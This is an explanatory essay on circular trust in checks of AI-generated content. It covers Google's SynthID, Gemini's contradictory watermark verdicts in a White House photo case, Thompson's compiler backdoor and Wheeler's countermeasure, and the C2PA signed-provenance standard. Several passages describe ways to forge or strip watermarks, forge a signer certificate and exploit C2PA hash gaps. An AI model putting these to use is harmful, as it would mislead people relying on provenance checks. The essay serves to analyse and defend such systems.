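# Circular Trust in Verifying Human Identity and Authentic Content in the Age of AI

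## What makes a verification circular

Trust in a check is circular when the result depends on the honesty or soundness of the thing being checked. Auditors and computer security engineers have long known about this problem. It now affects anyone trying to tell whether a picture, a text or an online account comes from a person or a machine, because the companies that build generative AI also run many of the tools for checking this.

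An episode from January 2026 has all the parts of a circular verification. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Less than an hour later, the White House's X account posted an image of the same scene that showed her in tears. To find out whether AI had altered the White House version, reporters at The Intercept, a US news site, followed Google's instructions and uploaded the file to Gemini, the company's chatbot. They asked whether the image carried SynthID, a hidden mark that Google's AI products put into the images they generate or edit. Gemini's answer was yes, and the reporters relied on it in *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026).

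When the reporters repeated the question later that day, Gemini called the image an authentic photograph. In a third test, it answered that Google's AI had not made the image. Google's staff could not reproduce the first answer and offered no explanation. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) points out that users have no easy way to look for the SynthID mark except through Google. Nobody outside the company could therefore tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third a miss. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini both looks for the mark and applies "its own reasoning". The second answer did not mention SynthID and may have come from reasoning alone.

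### Four roles and what they can share

Any check of this sort involves someone who makes a claim, someone who supplies evidence for it, a verifier who judges the evidence, and a relying party who acts on the result. The Intercept was the relying party here, and Google held the other three roles, at least for the question the reporters asked. Google claims that its products watermark what they make, supplies the evidence when its image generator writes the watermark, and judges that evidence with its watermark reader, the software that holds the key needed to find a given watermark.

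The same check can be circular for one claim and independent for another. By posting the image, the White House implied that it showed the arrest as it happened. Google had no part in that claim, so finding Google's mark in the image would be independent evidence against it. The check becomes circular when the finding bears on Google itself, for instance on whether a Google product made an embarrassing picture, because Google then has a reason to deny it and also holds the only tool that could show it. Nothing in the episode suggests that Google hid anything, and three contradictory answers look more like a software fault than a cover-up. But a relying party is no better off when a check fails through a fault rather than deceit, so the definition covers soundness as well as honesty.

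*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reading watermarks without trusting the provider, repeats the standard classification of audits: an organisation that audits itself conducts a first-party audit, a customer conducts a second-party audit, and an independent body conducts a third-party audit. Google's test for its own watermark is a first-party check, no matter how many outsiders run it. Hiring an outsider does not always remove the circularity, because separate roles can still share an owner, a method or a root key.

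The Levy Armstrong case is an example of shared ownership. This gives the verifier a possible motive and exposes both the evidence and the judgement to the same company's mistakes. It doesn't give the verifier any special insight. In a report carried by RNZ (2025), AFP's fact-checkers found AI tools failing to recognise images that the tools themselves had generated.

Separate companies can still depend on a shared method. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao also use SynthID, and that OpenAI runs its own page for checking files for it. Someone who tests a picture with both Google and OpenAI gets two results, but a weakness in the marking technique would probably undermine both.

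Circularity is harder to see when marking and detection share a root key. In the text watermark on which Luan and colleagues build, one secret key determines both where the mark goes and whether a detector finds it. An auditor with no financial tie to anyone involved could write new detection software, but if it used the provider's key, the result would still depend on how well the provider had protected that key, because anyone with a copy can write text that passes. Luan and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as evidence of origin only if nobody uses the key outside the declared system. They also warn that a writer without the key may be able to produce passing text by trial and error against the detector.

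### How much a pass is worth

Circularity comes in degrees, and probability theory supplies a measure. A passed check supports a claim in proportion to the ratio

P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false).

To update a belief, multiply the odds held before the check by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief exactly where it was. Suppose that a relying party begins at 50%, or odds of one to one, and the check then passes:

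| Who controls the check | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Ratio | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone independent of the subject | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| The subject | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Uncertain: a 10% chance that the subject does | 95% | 14% | 6.8 | 87% |

The 14% in the bottom row is the share of false claims that pass, averaged over two cases. The check is independent nine times in ten, when it passes 5% of false claims, and controlled by the subject one time in ten, when it passes 95%. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the ratio is 0.95/0.14 and the resulting belief is about 87%.

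Making the check more accurate can recover only part of the loss. Even if the independent version of the check never passed a false claim, the 10% chance of control would still limit the ratio to 10 and the belief to 91%. Cutting the chance of control to 1% while leaving the error rate at 5% would help more, raising the ratio to about 16 and the belief to 94%. A relying party therefore needs to know the chance of control as well as the published accuracy figure.

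The table assumes that the subject wants the check to pass. A result that hurts whoever controls the check is much more credible, since a dishonest controller would have suppressed it. Many first-party checks also give the right answer. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that in July 2026 the watermark exposed a hoax picture of Senator Mitch McConnell, even after people had screenshotted and reshared it.

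The ratio can also fall to 1 without dishonesty. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes a test at Lead Stories, a fact-checking site. Schenk had Gemini make an image and a video of a robot, and took a photograph and a clip of a real person with a phone. He then opened four Gemini chats, uploaded one file to each, asked about the watermark, and repeated the process with a second file of the opposite kind. In every chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second. The answer about the second file was the same whether or not it had the watermark, so the ratio was 1. Google fixed the fault after Lead Stories reported it.

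Schenk could find the fault because he knew where his files came from. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, had less evidence when it found that five images politicians had shared were flagged by Google's detector as made or edited with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this, but they had an interest in doing so. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

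Computer scientists recognized this problem in compilers decades ago. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler is used to produce the next. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed that this process can hide malicious code.

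Thompson began with a harmless case. Suppose programmers want the C compiler to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab, whose code number is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. From then on, they can define \v in the source as \v. The number is then only in the executable, which compiles it into every later version.

A saboteur can use the same trick. Thompson planted code in the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and mistranslated it to accept a password of his choosing as well as the proper one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added more code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both pieces whenever someone recompiled it. He could then compile once, install the result and delete both pieces from the source. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the source of either program,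 and recompiling the compiler's clean source would put the sabotage back. Honest and sabotaged compilers therefore pass source inspection equally often.

Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that someone could hide the same kind of attack in the processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

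The remedy, which Henry Spencer had sketched in a short posting in 1998, is to bring in a second, unrelated compiler. David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail. In the simplest case there is a suspect compiler A, along with source code s from which A supposedly compiled itself. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Compile s with an unrelated compiler T. The result, B, will differ from A bit by bit, because T translates in its own way. But B should behave as s prescribes, just as an honest A would.
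2. Compile s again, this time with B. Since B should behave like an honest A and receives the same input, its output should be identical to A, down to the last bit.
3. Compare that output with A. If they match, A contains nothing that is absent from s. If they differ, either A hides something or one of the method's assumptions has failed, such as the assumption that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input.

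The suspect compiler, A, never runs during the two compilations, so it cannot interfere with them. A more obvious test is to have A compile its own source and see whether it reproduces itself. Wheeler recommends this as a preliminary check that the tester has the right files and settings, but a sabotaged compiler can pass it too. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the two-compiler method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler used in industry. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. Someone must still read the source for malicious code, although that is far easier than reading an executable.

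### Where chains of checks end

Wheeler's method moves trust to T but doesn't remove the need for it. A sceptic could test T with another compiler, but would then have to trust that one. Every chain of checks ends at a trust anchor, which is a key, device or institution that the verifier accepts without further proof and uses as the basis for trusting other things.

Since an anchor is unavoidable, the practical aim is to find one that fails independently of what it certifies. Wheeler's other requirements for T are mostly modest. T may be slow, and it may even contain malicious code, so long as there is "justified confidence" that none of it affects this particular test. An attacker would have to subvert two development processes at once, which protects the tester. To keep those processes separate, Wheeler suggests choosing a T with a different code base, running it on a different processor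 and operating system, or using one older than A, since its developers could hardly have targeted a compiler that did not yet exist.

A second check adds more evidence when it is controlled separately from the first. Suppose a subject passes two checks like the one in the bottom row of the table, and the checks' ordinary errors are unrelated. If the subject's chance of controlling one check is independent of its chance of controlling the other, the two passes give a ratio of about 46 and a belief of 98%. If controlling one means controlling both, the ratio is below 10 and the belief is 91%. Adding more checks under the same possible controller would never raise the belief above 91%.

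The Intercept's reporters did have separate anchors for part of their story. Levy Armstrong's attorney was at the scene and told them that she had not cried. He had a stake in her account, but the photograph from Noem, on the government's side, matched what he said. No fault in Google's software could have affected either his account or the photograph. Together, the two made a strong case that someone had altered the picture, but they could not show whose AI had done it. The only anchor for that claim was Google's.

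### The technical terms

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different string, and if the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not who made them.

A *digital signature* adds evidence of who signed a file. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key and the file's hash to compute a value that anyone can test with the public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed this exact file. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that the content may still be false and that confidence in it depends on confidence in the signer.

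A *certificate* ties a public key to a name. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds a signing key, signs the certificate, often with a key that a higher authority has certified. The chain ends in a root key, and checking tools keep a trust list of the authorities whose signatures they accept. If two otherwise unconnected companies hold certificates under the same root, a thief who steals the root key can impersonate both.

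A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in content during generation. In the text scheme that Luan and colleagues adapt, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, then makes the model more likely to choose a green one. Anyone with the key can then count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an ordinary 200-word passage will contain about 100 green words, and fewer than one in a hundred million such passages will contain 140 or more by chance. Rewriting the text gradually removes the signal, and the absence of a watermark proves little, because the text may come from a model that doesn't add one.

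An *AI detector* is a trained classifier that guesses from the content alone whether a machine made it. It needs neither a key nor the provider's cooperation, but with no deliberate mark to find, it can rely only on resemblance to earlier examples. ZeroGPT offers one, and its chief executive told NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that resizing, compression, blur and unusual lighting can cause false alarms on real images. He added that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. This is a problem because those are pictures that journalists most need to check.

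An *attestation* is a statement, signed by hardware, about which device and software produced a result. For example, a camera might use a signing key stored in a protected chip to attest that an image came from its sensor. The anchor is then the manufacturer and the assumption that nobody has extracted the key.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Luan and colleagues use this kind of proof to let a provider's detection service show that it used the key it had committed to, without revealing the key. Such a proof guarantees that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the facts used in it were true. If the issuer recorded the wrong date of birth, the proof of age will still be valid.

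### Five places to start

Proposals for verifying content and people can be sorted by where trust begins. Some start with the AI provider, which can mark its output as it generates it. Kohli (2026) takes this approach in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* by opening Google's watermark reader to the public. Young and colleagues prioritize signed records of a file's origin and edits, which a checking tool accepts if the signer's certificate leads back to a shared trust list. Other proposals certify people instead of files, using personhood credentials such as World ID that show that the holder is a real person without revealing which one. Luan and colleagues have much in common with advocates of outside checking, who hold that trust should begin with people who can test a provider's results without relying on its good faith. Others would leave the judgement to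 human institutions such as newsrooms and courts. CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) takes a similar view, cautioning journalists against expecting technology to solve the problems it has caused.

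## The case for letting AI companies verify their own output

A company that runs a generative AI model has an advantage over outside checkers because it can mark every picture, clip and paragraph before anyone else sees it, then look for the mark later. Everyone else has to work backwards from the finished file. In *SynthID-Image*, the Google DeepMind team's account of how it marks pictures, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) stress that "establishing provenance is materially different from detecting AI-generated content". A mark can show whose model made a picture, which an AI detector doesn't do even when it correctly identifies the picture as AI-generated.

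Detecting AI text may also get harder for outsiders. Dathathri, See and colleagues point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), another DeepMind paper, that AI detectors depend on differences between human and machine writing, which may shrink as models improve. Watermark detection doesn't rely on those differences.

The rest of the argument is that the company that made the content should also check it, because nobody else safely can. Reading today's marks requires a secret that the provider holds, and publishing it would help forgers put the mark on things the provider's models never made. Neither Google nor OpenAI tells users to rely on that check alone. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that "no single provenance technique is enough on its own".

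The argument is strongest for models that a company keeps on its own servers. When a company releases a model for anyone to download, it no longer controls whether the output gets a mark.

### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID watermarks images using two neural networks. An encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small to notice, and a decoder scores how strongly any picture shows the watermark. Because the encoder runs just after a picture is generated, Google can use the same encoder for all its image models, including future ones.

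Gowal and colleagues train the two networks together. In simplified form, they look for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise

errors on g(τ(f(x))) + errors on g(τ(x)), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, τ is a random edit such as a crop or compression, and d measures how different two images look to a person. The first term covers marked images that the decoder misses, and the second covers unmarked images that it flags. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. A higher limit would help the mark survive edits, but people would start to see it.

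A score becomes a yes or no only once someone sets a threshold. Gowal and colleagues do this by comparing each new score with the scores of a reserve of images already known to be marked or unmarked. If only one unmarked image in a thousand scores as high as the new one, the chance of a false alarm at that score is about 0.1%. The method doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, but the reserve has to resemble the images people will submit. The reader can also return no answer in doubtful cases.

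The mark can also carry a *payload*, a hidden message that distinguishes one model or customer from another. In SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, the payload is 136 bits long. DeepMind trains detection and payload reading as separate tasks, so the decoder may find a mark in a damaged file without recovering the message.

### How SynthID marks text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text leaves the model alone and changes only the picking:

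1. A hash function combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary several scores of 0 or 1, which Dathathri and colleagues call g-values.
3. The software draws a batch of candidates using the model's own probabilities. In the paper's example there are eight, and a likely word may appear more than once.
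4. The software pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one in each pair with the higher first g-value, breaking ties by chance. It pairs the four survivors by their second g-value and the last two by their third. The winner becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues call this *tournament sampling*. To check a passage, the reader uses the key to recompute the g-values of every token and takes their mean:

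score = sum of all g-values / (number of tokens × number of rounds).

Ordinary text scores about 0.5, because half of all g-values are 1. Watermarked text should score higher. Whoever checks the text needs the key but not the language model, so checking takes little compute. Averaged over all possible seeds, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. User feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses showed no loss of quality.

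The mark is weak wherever the model has little choice of words. In the first round, the chance that at least one of two paired candidates has a g-value of 1 is 3/4 if they are different words and 1/2 if they are the same word. If the model is evenly split between two words at every step, half of the pairs will contain different words, and the winners' average g-value will be 0.625. If the model is 99% sure of one word, only about 2% of pairs will contain different words, and the average will be 0.505.

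Chance typically moves the first-round average of an ordinary 200-token passage about 0.035 away from 0.5. A score of 0.625 would stand out, but 0.505 would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Each further round adds evidence, but less than the one before. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds.

OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, released in October 2026, uses a different sampling method but has the same weakness. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's interview with the method's first author, gives OpenAI's figures for passages on psychology. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text, it caught about 95% of marked 400-token passages and about 80% of 200-token ones. Detection was markedly worse for mathematical text, and in one test editing cut the rate for 400-token passages from 92% to as little as 17%.

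### Why providers keep the secrets

A company can publish its watermarking method while keeping its key secret. Google had already released the code for its text watermark by May 2025, when *SynthID Detector* announced a tool that selected testers could use to read its marks. Other developers can use the method with their own keys, but they cannot read Gemini's marks without Google's key. Less of an image watermarking system can be published safely, because its trained networks serve much of the purpose that a key serves for text. Releasing the decoder would therefore let anyone read the marks.

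Attackers can remove some watermarks and forge others. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. One of their defences is to limit queries, because unlimited access to the detector would help attackers test forgeries. They also consider how a company deploys the networks that add and detect watermarks. Keeping both in-house exposes less than offering them as a service or releasing them.

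A leak would also be hard to undo. Google can update its decoder at any time, but the decoder must still recognise the mark that an earlier encoder put on pictures already in circulation. If forgers learned to imitate that mark, Google could not stop accepting it without losing the ability to identify billions of older files.

These are good reasons to restrict access, but they don't show that the provider must be the only one with access. A provider could let a few outside bodies use its reader under contract without giving it to forgers. It may also be possible to read a mark without a secret. Gowal and colleagues list marks that anyone could check through digital signatures as a goal for future work, though these would need larger payloads. For now, only the key holder can read the marks in the systems that Google and OpenAI have chosen to deploy.

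### What Google and OpenAI offer

Google opened its standalone reader, the SynthID Detector, to the public on 7 October 2026. It also reads the marks of OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, "and soon, Apple", according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, plus 240,000 years of audio, according to company figures that Constantin reports. People now make more than a million checks a day through Search, the Gemini app and Chrome.

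*Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's totals for marked files as 10 billion items in May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later. Nobody outside Google can audit these counts, although the company has no obvious need to inflate them by much. The counts also don't measure how many AI-made files have no mark.

Users of the new site upload an image, video or audio file and are told only whether the reader detected a watermark. This avoids a problem The Intercept ran into, when Gemini mixed a search for the mark with its own reasoning. However, Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports daily limits and a ban on bulk checking by software. Users must also sign in. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. A reporter who wants to check a confidential picture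 for Google's watermark must therefore give Google a copy.

OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. Its verification page covers only OpenAI's own output. The page looks for SynthID marks and for Content Credentials, the signed records that OpenAI also attaches to images. Developers can automate checks up to a limit, which organisations can apply to raise. Two companies using the same watermarking technology have therefore set different limits on automated checks, which suggests that a provider can control misuse either by vetting heavy users or by banning automated checks.

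OpenAI has been more cautious with text. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access to its watermark reader first. Other providers are also adding text watermarks, including Anthropic, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

### How much an alarm is worth

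The best published accuracy figure for SynthID's image watermark comes from DeepMind itself. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, using 30 kinds of edit, such as crops, filters and compression. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the edits at their most severe. At that setting, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked images, compared with 83.37% for the next-best system, from Meta. It detected every unedited marked image and 98.06% of marked images with the harshest combinations of edits.

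Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. How far an alarm deserves that confidence depends on how common marked files are among those that people check. The table applies DeepMind's rates to a million files:

| Share of files with the mark | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
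|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50% |
| 1% | 9,972 | 990 | 91% |
| 10% | 99,720 | 900 | 99% |
| 50% | 498,600 | 500 | 99.9% |

How much trust an alarm deserves depends on which pictures are being checked, even when the reader's accuracy stays the same. The bottom rows are probably closest to the case of a journalist with a suspicious picture, where an alarm is strong evidence. The top rows may be more realistic for a newspaper scanning its whole photo archive, and many of the alarms there could be false.

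The false-alarm rate matters far more here than a few points of detection. Suppose a university checked a million passages of 200 tokens, 1% of which carried OpenAI's text mark. At OpenAI's published rates, the reader would raise about 8,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so most of the accused writers would be innocent. The risk of false accusations is a better argument for restricting the text reader than the fear of forgers. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 description of the French company's own keyed watermark and reader, gives detection rates of 91–95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 91% detection, about 90% of alarms on the same million passages would be correct.

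A positive result also proves less than many people will assume. Google's result doesn't distinguish an AI-generated picture from a real photograph retouched with AI. OpenAI states on its help page that a match doesn't show who created the content or that it is accurate, unedited or in its proper context.

### What a clean result means

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because an AI-made file may carry no mark for even an accurate reader to find. Suppose that half of 1,000 files are AI-made and that 40% of those, or 200 files, carry the mark. At DeepMind's rates, the reader finds all but about one of them. That leaves roughly 800 files with a clean result, of which about 300 are AI-made. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a file is AI-made only from 50% to about 38%.

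Even a perfect decoder would barely change this, since the 300 AI-made files have no mark to find. But if 90% of the AI-made files carried the mark, a clean result would lower the chance that a file is AI-made to about 9%. Google can therefore make its clean results more informative by recruiting partners to use the mark, and Apple's arrival should help.

Even the partners' content can go unmarked or undetected. OpenAI warns that a check can miss its content if the content predates marking, comes from an unsupported product or has lost its signals through editing, or if an audio clip is too short. Google doesn't mark certain nearly uniform images, because the mark would be visible. In May 2026, Google named ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, as an adopter, but ElevenLabs wasn't among the four companies on the detector's front page in October.

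Both companies disclose the limits of their tools. Google warns users on its site, "This is not a general AI detector", and OpenAI's tool gives no definite conclusion when it finds nothing. People may still read "watermark not detected" as "real", and many users of a site open to everyone will never have seen those warnings.

### When users have only the provider's word

Matching a file to its own products, as in the McConnell hoax, goes against a company's interest, so anyone relying on the match needs the reader to work properly but doesn't have to worry much about the company's motives. The reader can still be wrong, and Google acknowledges that it can, very rarely, flag a file that never had a mark.

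A clean result gives less protection against a bad motive. A provider could benefit without lying, by being slow to repair a fault that causes misses. Outsiders can catch some of these faults with their own test files, as Schenk did. Constantin notes that Reuters found Meta's checker missed cropped images from Meta's own generator.

Disputes over attribution are even harder. The politicians in Full Fact's investigation could not examine Google's evidence. Public users see only the verdict, not the score, threshold or payload. Attribution is also more fragile than simple detection. When Gowal and colleagues made SynthID-O rely on matching the payload, its detection rate under the harshest edits fell from 99.72% to just under 99%, and to about 92% for combinations of edits.

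Accuracy claims depend most on the provider. DeepMind developed the system, chose the edits, ran its rivals' software and reported the scores. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the paper describes the test in detail and most of the competing systems are available for others to run. But the tested version was SynthID-O, and Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents for the public site. ImageNet photographs also poorly represent the logos, sketches and screenshots that people will upload.

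To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%, an outsider would have to check about 3,000 unmarked files and find no false alarms. Testing those files under 30 kinds of edit would take 90,000 checks. Google can defend its daily limits and ban on bulk queries as protection against forgers, but they also prevent the public from running this test, so only a tester with Google's permission could do it.

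OpenAI's use of SynthID creates a limited exception to this. Someone who suspects a picture came from ChatGPT can submit it to both OpenAI's page and Google's site, and OpenAI would find it difficult to hide a match that Google reports. A picture from Gemini can't be cross-checked this way, because OpenAI's page doesn't test for Google's marks.

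## The case for signed file histories and a shared list of trusted signers

Anyone can test a digital signature with the signer's public key, so a reporter can check one without the signer's permission or a secret decoder. This is the main advantage of signed file histories over SynthID. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard for these histories, which it calls Content Credentials. According to AgentWiki, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded C2PA in 2021. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that the coalition had more than 500 members by July 2026.

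C2PA's supporters want the camera or AI tool to record a file's origin when it makes the file and to sign that record, so that anyone can look the signer up on a public list instead of guessing where a suspicious picture came from. Both real photographs and AI-made pictures would get a record. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain Google's view that if only AI-made content has a label, people wrongly assume that everything else is real. Google therefore wants its phones to separate files with verifiable proof of how they were made from files without it. At Microsoft, Young and colleagues call "certifying reality itself" a priority.

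### One photograph from shutter to screen

Leica's M11-P was the first camera with Content Credentials built in. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, shows what happens when a photographer edits one of its pictures in *Leica Launches World's First Camera with Content Credentials*. The group's interview with Leica, *Content Credentials arrives in the SL3-S camera*, and C2PA's own documents supply the details:

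1. The photographer takes a picture. Leica keeps the camera's private key in a secure chip. On the production line, Germany's federal printing house issued a certificate for this one camera.
2. The camera writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as the time of capture and the device. Every manifest must include an assertion about actions, in this case "created", and another that ties the manifest to the file.
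3. To make that tie, which C2PA calls a *hard binding*, the camera computes a hash of the file.
4. The camera lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file.
5. The camera also puts its certificate in the manifest, so that checking tools can trace the chain to a root.
6. A time-stamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed record of the time. Certificates expire, and this record lets someone confirm years later that the certificate was still valid when the camera signed. A camera with no connection can obtain the stamp later, as long as its certificate hasn't expired.
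7. The photographer opens the picture in Photoshop and replaces the sky. Photoshop checks the camera's manifest and records the result.
8. On export, Photoshop adds a second manifest, with its own signature. This manifest lists the Leica photograph as an *ingredient*, describes the edit and contains a hash of the new file.
9. A reader uploads the picture to Verify, the initiative's public checking site. Verify recomputes the hash, tests the signature, follows the certificate chain to a trust list and displays the history.

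Leica uses one certificate per camera, which reduces privacy because anyone could link the pictures a camera has signed. Google's Pixel 10 phone avoids this by using a new key and certificate for every photograph, according to Lynch and Hanna. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA itself acknowledges people could lose control over personal information through its system.

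### What a valid signature proves

If every test in the last step succeeds, the reader knows who held the signing certificate and that nobody has since changed the bytes covered by the hash. The tests don't show whether the assertions are true, and C2PA (2025) writes in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* that Content Credentials "do not provide value judgments" on this. For example, a camera set to the wrong date will sign that date, and even a correctly set camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene.

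Since version 2.0, the core standard has covered tools and their signing keys, and has left the identity of people and organisations, including whoever took the picture, to a separate standard. Perry and Scouten (2025) explain in *C2PA & CAWG* that this second standard lets a publisher add its own signature to a manifest. Most individuals have no signing certificate, so a platform such as Adobe can gather evidence about them, for instance that they control a particular Instagram account, and sign on their behalf. The reliability of the name then depends on how well the platform checked it.

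A history also gets harder to verify as it gets longer. The camera's hash covers the original photograph, so it cannot match the version with the new sky. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, fully verifying an ingredient requires access to the ingredient's data. A reader who has only the final picture can confirm that Photoshop recorded a successful check of the Leica file, but cannot repeat that check and so has to trust Photoshop's record of it.

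Even the narrower promise, that nobody has changed the file, has had weaknesses. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined version 2.2 of the standard and several tools that check manifests. They also used formal methods, searching a mathematical model of the protocol for attacks that its rules allow. They found that an attacker could alter the time stamp and that conforming tools gave inconsistent results.

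An attacker could also change some parts of a file without detection. The manifest sits inside the file it describes, so the hash has to skip some bytes, and the rules allowed changes to those bytes. A companion paper with the same main title, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), argues that a checking tool should detect a change to any bit of the file. It also criticises C2PA's advocates for sometimes overstating what the technology delivers. C2PA adopted some of the team's fixes in version 2.3 (January 2026). Further revisions may close the remaining gaps, but no revision can make a signature prove that a statement is true.

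### Finding a lost manifest

Hard bindings can also fail when nobody has tampered with the file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that compressing a picture or converting it to another format breaks the hash, even if nobody can see a difference. Social media platforms routinely resize pictures, and many remove the manifest.

C2PA addresses this problem with the *durable credential*. The tool that makes the file also adds a watermark containing an identifier and deposits a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If the attached manifest is lost, a checking tool can read the identifier and retrieve the copy. If there is no watermark, the checking tool can search with a *fingerprint*, a compact summary of the picture's appearance that survives small changes. Different pictures can share a fingerprint, so C2PA recommends that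 a person review these matches.

The recovered manifest still contains the original hash, which won't match if a platform compressed the picture. The manifest can then show only which picture this one probably came from, not whether someone also removed a face. Durable credentials are therefore good at recovering a picture's history, but after the picture has been shared on social media, they often can't restore the proof that nobody has changed it. The search also depends on whoever runs the repository. C2PA doesn't run one, and the operator may be the company that signed the manifest.

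### How a signer gets onto the list

In late 2023, a hobbyist showed that a valid signature doesn't establish who signed a file unless someone checks who issued the certificate. The hobbyist made a certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG", copied the metadata from a real M11-P photograph and used the Content Authenticity Initiative's free software to sign a picture not taken with a Leica. The Verify site listed Leica as the signer and displayed the company's red logo. The signature was valid because the hobbyist held the private key that matched the certificate. The site had apparently checked for Leica's name but not whether the key was Leica's.

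Version 2.0 of the standard, published in January 2024, introduced an official trust list. A tool that follows the list won't accept a homemade certificate with Leica's name on it, so a forger now needs to steal a real key or get a real product to sign something false. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* describes an example of the second method, in which a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a jet.

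C2PA at first maintained an interim list of trusted signers internally. It soft-launched its Conformance Program in June 2025, and the program now decides which authorities and products qualify. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under the old list while their certificates were valid still pass, but tools that accept them must distinguish them from files signed under the new one. Verify was still using the interim list after the freeze, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

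The program publishes a list of certificate authorities, a list of time-stamping authorities and a register of conforming products. Anyone can browse all three on the Conformance Explorer website. Only products the program has approved can get signing certificates from the listed authorities.

Each signing certificate also records an *assurance level*, a measure of how confident a reader can be that the product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two levels so far. C2PA sets the highest level a product can reach, but the certificate for a particular copy may have a lower one, so a phone that has missed security updates might rank below others of the same model. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2. Young and colleagues point out that C2PA has yet to decide how checking tools should show these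 levels to the public.

The value of a listing depends on how C2PA vets applicants. They sign a legal agreement, describe their product's security and answer questions from the program's staff. At launch, they vouched for their own compliance. Scott Perry, who helped to design the program, acknowledged in a May 2025 talk summarised in ToIP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Six months later, Perry and Scouten's slides gave "2Q2026?" as the date for independent checks and two further levels.

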